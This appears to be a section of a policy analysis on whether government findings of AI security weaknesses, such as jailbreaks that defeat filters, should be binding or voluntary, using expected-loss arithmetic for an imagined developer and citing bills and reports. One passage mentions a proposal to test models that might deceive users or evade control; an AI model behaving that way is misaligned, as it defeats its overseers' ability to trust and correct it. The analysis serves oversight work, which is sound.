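Binding rules are mostly written before anyone has found a weakness, so they can require a developer to encrypt its weights but can't identify a particular prompt that defeats its filter. Tests can identify specific weaknesses like this. A government could therefore sensibly require well-understood protections and offer voluntary advice on new weaknesses.

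Binding requirements also don't guarantee follow-up. Warner's bill would require a developer to hand over its model, but it wouldn't require the NSA to check whether the developer fixed anything. Among the AI rules now in force, only the EU's clearly let a regulator order a developer to fix a particular weakness.

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four approaches after studying security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They rated government-enforced standards high on both security and compliance, but expected them to burden companies most. They rated voluntary collaboration low on both, but expected it to burden companies least. Conditions on federal purchases and industry-run certification fell in between, with certification rated lower than purchase conditions on security.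 These ratings are informed judgements. The researchers found too little public data on regulated companies' security to conclude which regime works best.

### Why a developer may decline a worthwhile fix

Suppose that a government test finds a weakness in the coding model of Larkfield, the imagined developer. The fix costs $4 million and would remove the risk entirely. Without it, there is a 10% chance of a compromise that would cost Larkfield $20 million and cost everyone, Larkfield included, $100 million. The expected losses from doing nothing are:

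- for Larkfield, 0.10 × $20 million = $2 million
- for everyone, 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million

The fix would cost Larkfield $4 million and avoid an expected loss of $2 million, so on money alone Larkfield would decline it. Society would avoid an expected loss of $10 million for the same $4 million, a net gain of $6 million. The fix would be a bad purchase for Larkfield even if the NSA explained the weakness perfectly.

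An expected penalty of P changes the decision if

$2 million + P > $4 million

so P has to be more than $2 million. If the regulator catches violations only a quarter of the time, the fine F has to satisfy

0.25 × F > $2 million

which means a fine of more than $8 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a House draft with a penalty of the same size. A $1 million fine would not change Larkfield's decision even if the regulator caught every violation, unless one neglected weakness counted as several.

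Liability, government purchasing, and subsidies could also close the $2 million gap. If courts made Larkfield pay more than $20 million of the $80 million that other people would lose, its expected loss would exceed the cost of the fix. The threat of losing a government customer could have the same effect. The government could also make the fix cheaper. If the NSA supplied a tested design that brought the cost below $2 million, Larkfield would adopt it without any pressure. NNSA's help with the nuclear classifier was partly a subsidy of this kind.

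Guidance alone can work if Larkfield underestimated its risk. Suppose the true chance of a compromise is 30% and Larkfield assumed 10%. Once it believes the warning, its expected loss rises from $2 million to $6 million, so it pays for the fix willingly. The fix is worth the money to Larkfield if the chance is above 20% (4 ÷ 20), and to society if it is above 4% (4 ÷ 100).

| True chance of a compromise | Is the fix worthwhile for everyone? | Does a well-informed Larkfield make it? |
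|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | No | No |
| 4% to 20% | Yes | Only under pressure, or with help |
| Above 20% | Yes | Yes |

Binding requirements help in the middle row but do harm in the top row, where an agency that turned every recommendation into an order would force Larkfield to waste money. Much of the disagreement over whether guidance should be legally binding is about how many findings fall into each row, which nobody has measured. Theft of model weights probably belongs in the bottom row more often than misuse does.

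Safeguards against jailbreaks rarely remove a risk entirely. If the fix halved the chance of a compromise, from 10% to 5%, it would save society $5 million and Larkfield $1 million. The fix would still be worth making to society, but for Larkfield to make it, the expected penalty would have to exceed $3 million, which means a fine of more than $12 million at the same detection rate. Real companies also care about things this arithmetic leaves out, including their reputation and the views of their staff, so some would make the fix anyway.

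### The case for voluntary guidance

Developers may show more to a tester that can't punish them. SecureWorld reported in May that every major American frontier lab was taking part in CAISI's voluntary evaluations, even though CAISI had no power to compel them. Warner's bill would require developers to hand over files, but a law can't easily make engineers volunteer, in a weekly call, which parts of a filter worry them.

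This argument from candour is good, but it depends on the assumption that enforcement ends cooperation. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors in many of the binding regimes they studied also acted as advisers, helping companies apply general rules and close gaps. A developer would probably still be more guarded with an inspector than with a partner. Separating the two roles would help, because engineers could then raise concerns with people who don't set fines.

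Informal advice is also fast because a tester can phone a developer about a suspicion, while a regulator preparing an order needs evidence that will survive a legal challenge. But a regulator can phone first too, and the EU's AI Office starts with technical discussions. Speed is an easier problem to solve than a developer's disagreement with the advice.

Requirements can go out of date. For example, the RAND report cites an independent review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical sites in more than a decade. Some sites considered the standards no longer relevant.

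One remedy is to set the goal in law and leave the method open. The payment card industry's security standard and the EU's code both take this approach by accepting substitute measures. Assessors then have a harder job, because they have to judge whether an unfamiliar defence works. Voluntary guidance isn't always up to date either, and the guidance that Congress ordered from the NSA in 2025 has apparently not come out.

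Companies may also follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them. Mitch and colleagues expect this of certification run by the industry. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the White House's September accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions open. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, rates self-regulation the weakest of four approaches, partly because some safeguards mean little without an independent body to vouch for them. It finds self-regulation has one advantage, which is in keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor.

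A country that imports its AI may worry most about losing access to it. In December, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that acting alone could cut Britain off from overseas models, including those it needs to defend itself. The government wants an international agreement instead and plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue one.

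A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. "Released models cannot be recalled", she said (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She wanted the tests to include models with published weights.

Reynolds's objection is strong for Britain, because a developer could launch there later or not at all. It is much weaker for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and weaker for the EU, whose market is harder to abandon. An agreement among several large markets would largely address it.

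### The case for requirements

A voluntary scheme doesn't cover developers that choose not to join. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted government-set standards and compulsory independent audits.

The American power grid is an example of a shift from voluntary standards toward binding ones. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, utilities formed a body to promote voluntary reliability standards. Some utilities didn't fully follow them, and the body itself asked for legal powers. In 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress authorized enforceable standards.

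The comparison isn't exact, because a careless AI developer can't break a rival's model the way a careless utility can bring down its neighbours' supply. But an attacker who wants help from an AI needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, so the developer with the weakest safeguards matters more than the average one. A scheme that only careful companies join may therefore reduce the danger less than its membership suggests.

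A developer willing to follow voluntary guidance may still hold back if its rivals don't follow it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examined labs' own safety policies and their pledges to governments, notes that companies change such commitments unilaterally. When one company weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to do the same.

A rule that binds both companies can help even without a large fine. Suppose $3 million of Larkfield's $4 million cost is sales it would lose to a rival that skips the same fix and launches first. If both companies have to make the fix, Larkfield no longer risks losing those sales, and its cost falls to $1 million. That is less than its own expected loss of $2 million, so Larkfield now gains from the fix.

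Foreign competition complicates the case for binding requirements. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs warned in CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* that making American AI much harder to develop could push customers towards less transparent alternatives. A law that applies to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's does, reduces this problem for commercial services but does little about model weights that anyone can download from abroad.

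The best-supported argument for binding requirements is that they can include checks on compliance. Under the American health privacy law HIPAA, the government at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When officials began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. In 2019, auditors found similar gaps, including missing multifactor authentication, at defence contractors that had vouched for their own compliance. Both groups already had legal duties, so requirements are also weak when nobody checks compliance.

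Checking compliance takes staff, whom governments often don't fund. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and at one point 60 investigators enforced it, or one for about every 17,000. Staffing would be far easier for AI because there are so few frontier labs. Fatima Faisal Khan, writing in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five and suggests that the government could start assessing them itself sooner than it could build a private industry to do so. Each assessment would take much more skill than a HIPAA audit, though. Outside assessors also sometimes miss problems. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used to certify payment card security found that some missed known weaknesses.

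Laws also tend to survive a change of government better than executive orders do. They can still lapse, though developers and agencies can plan around an expiry date. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical security programme expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce the programme's rules.

### Mixed designs

Governments have options between advice that a developer can silently ignore and an order to follow all of it. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told CPO Magazine that voluntary programmes can work, "but only when they create real accountability". Her main example was software flaw reporting, which became more effective once organisations set up clear reporting channels, response timelines and legal protection.

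Under a duty to respond in writing, a developer that receives a serious finding would have, say, ten business days to tell the agency what it has done or why it has done nothing. It could still refuse to follow the agency's advice. This duty would add little burden, avoid forcing a bad fix, and give officials a record that they would not have under section 704. A good response might also persuade the agency that its advice was wrong.

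A developer's lawyers might draft a letter that reveals nothing. To guard against this, the agency could ask for specifics, such as the date of the fix and the attack's success rate before and after, and the law could penalise false answers. If the law also required the fix, honest answers would reveal every violation, so a smaller fine would be enough to deter them. In Larkfield's case, the fine would need to exceed only $2 million instead of $8 million.

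Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would be stronger than a duty to respond to individual findings, because a developer would have to defend its whole approach. It would suit weaknesses that nobody has tested for yet, but the meaning of "reasonable" would be open to much dispute.

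**Legal protection for developers that follow advice** works only if they would otherwise be liable. Suppose again that the fix halves the chance of a compromise, and that a compromise would cost Larkfield $20 million in its own losses and another $40 million in court-ordered payments for other people's losses.

| Larkfield's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No fix | 0.10 × $60 million = $6 million |
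| Fix, without protection | 0.05 × $60 million = $3 million |
| Fix, with protection | 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million |

The fix costs $4 million and would save Larkfield only $3 million, so Larkfield declines it. Protection from liability raises the saving to $5 million, which is enough for Larkfield to accept. But victims then lose an expected $2 million in compensation. Complete protection would also give the developer no legal reason to do more than the agency recommended, even though the agency may have missed something. A court could instead treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which would keep some of the incentive to do more.

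**Confirmation by retest.** An outside tester would repeat the attack, with variations, before anyone called the weakness fixed. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes a contractual version for models that might deceive their users or evade control. The Defense Department would set acceptable failure rates in its agreements for prototypes, and a model that behaved worryingly in realistic trials would return to controlled testing. The same approach could apply to jailbreaks.

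If a developer can't release its model until the retest is finished, a short-staffed agency could delay the release indefinitely. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law avoids this by requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release without giving it the power to block them. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the rule would then be binding only as far as CAISI had the capacity to do the evaluations. A compromise would let the developer release on time but require it to disclose that the retest was incomplete, which would have been useful to know about GPT-5.5.

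Warner's bill is weaker on this point. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no process for resolving disputes over the results. The law firm thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form during this Congress. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate.

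An agency could begin with a private recommendation, follow it with a formal notice and a deadline, and issue a binding order only if the developer still did nothing. Most developers would never receive an order, but knowing that one was possible would give them a reason to take the recommendation seriously. A published procedure would also be fairer than the informal pressure that critics say already makes some voluntary schemes compulsory in practice.

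The closest American proposal is the FRONTIER Act. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days unless renewed. Because an order would depend on the danger rather than on whether the developer had ignored advice, the act would cover emergencies but not a series of moderate weaknesses that a company never fixes.

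A rule for neglected recommendations would have to define neglect carefully. A developer hasn't neglected a recommendation if it explains why it disagrees and an independent expert finds the explanation reasonable. Without that exception, each recommendation would in effect become mandatory after a delay, and developers would have less reason to be candid with testers. The rule could also be limited to findings that the agency had marked as serious from the start.

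The leading companies disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. OpenAI proposed an evaluator without that power. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. The power to block is much more useful if the tests are good. Khan warns that there are still no agreed methods for measuring several of the most serious risks, and that Congress could remove state laws before a federal replacement can function. A duty to respond in writing doesn't depend on agreed methods for measuring risk, so Congress could introduce it first.
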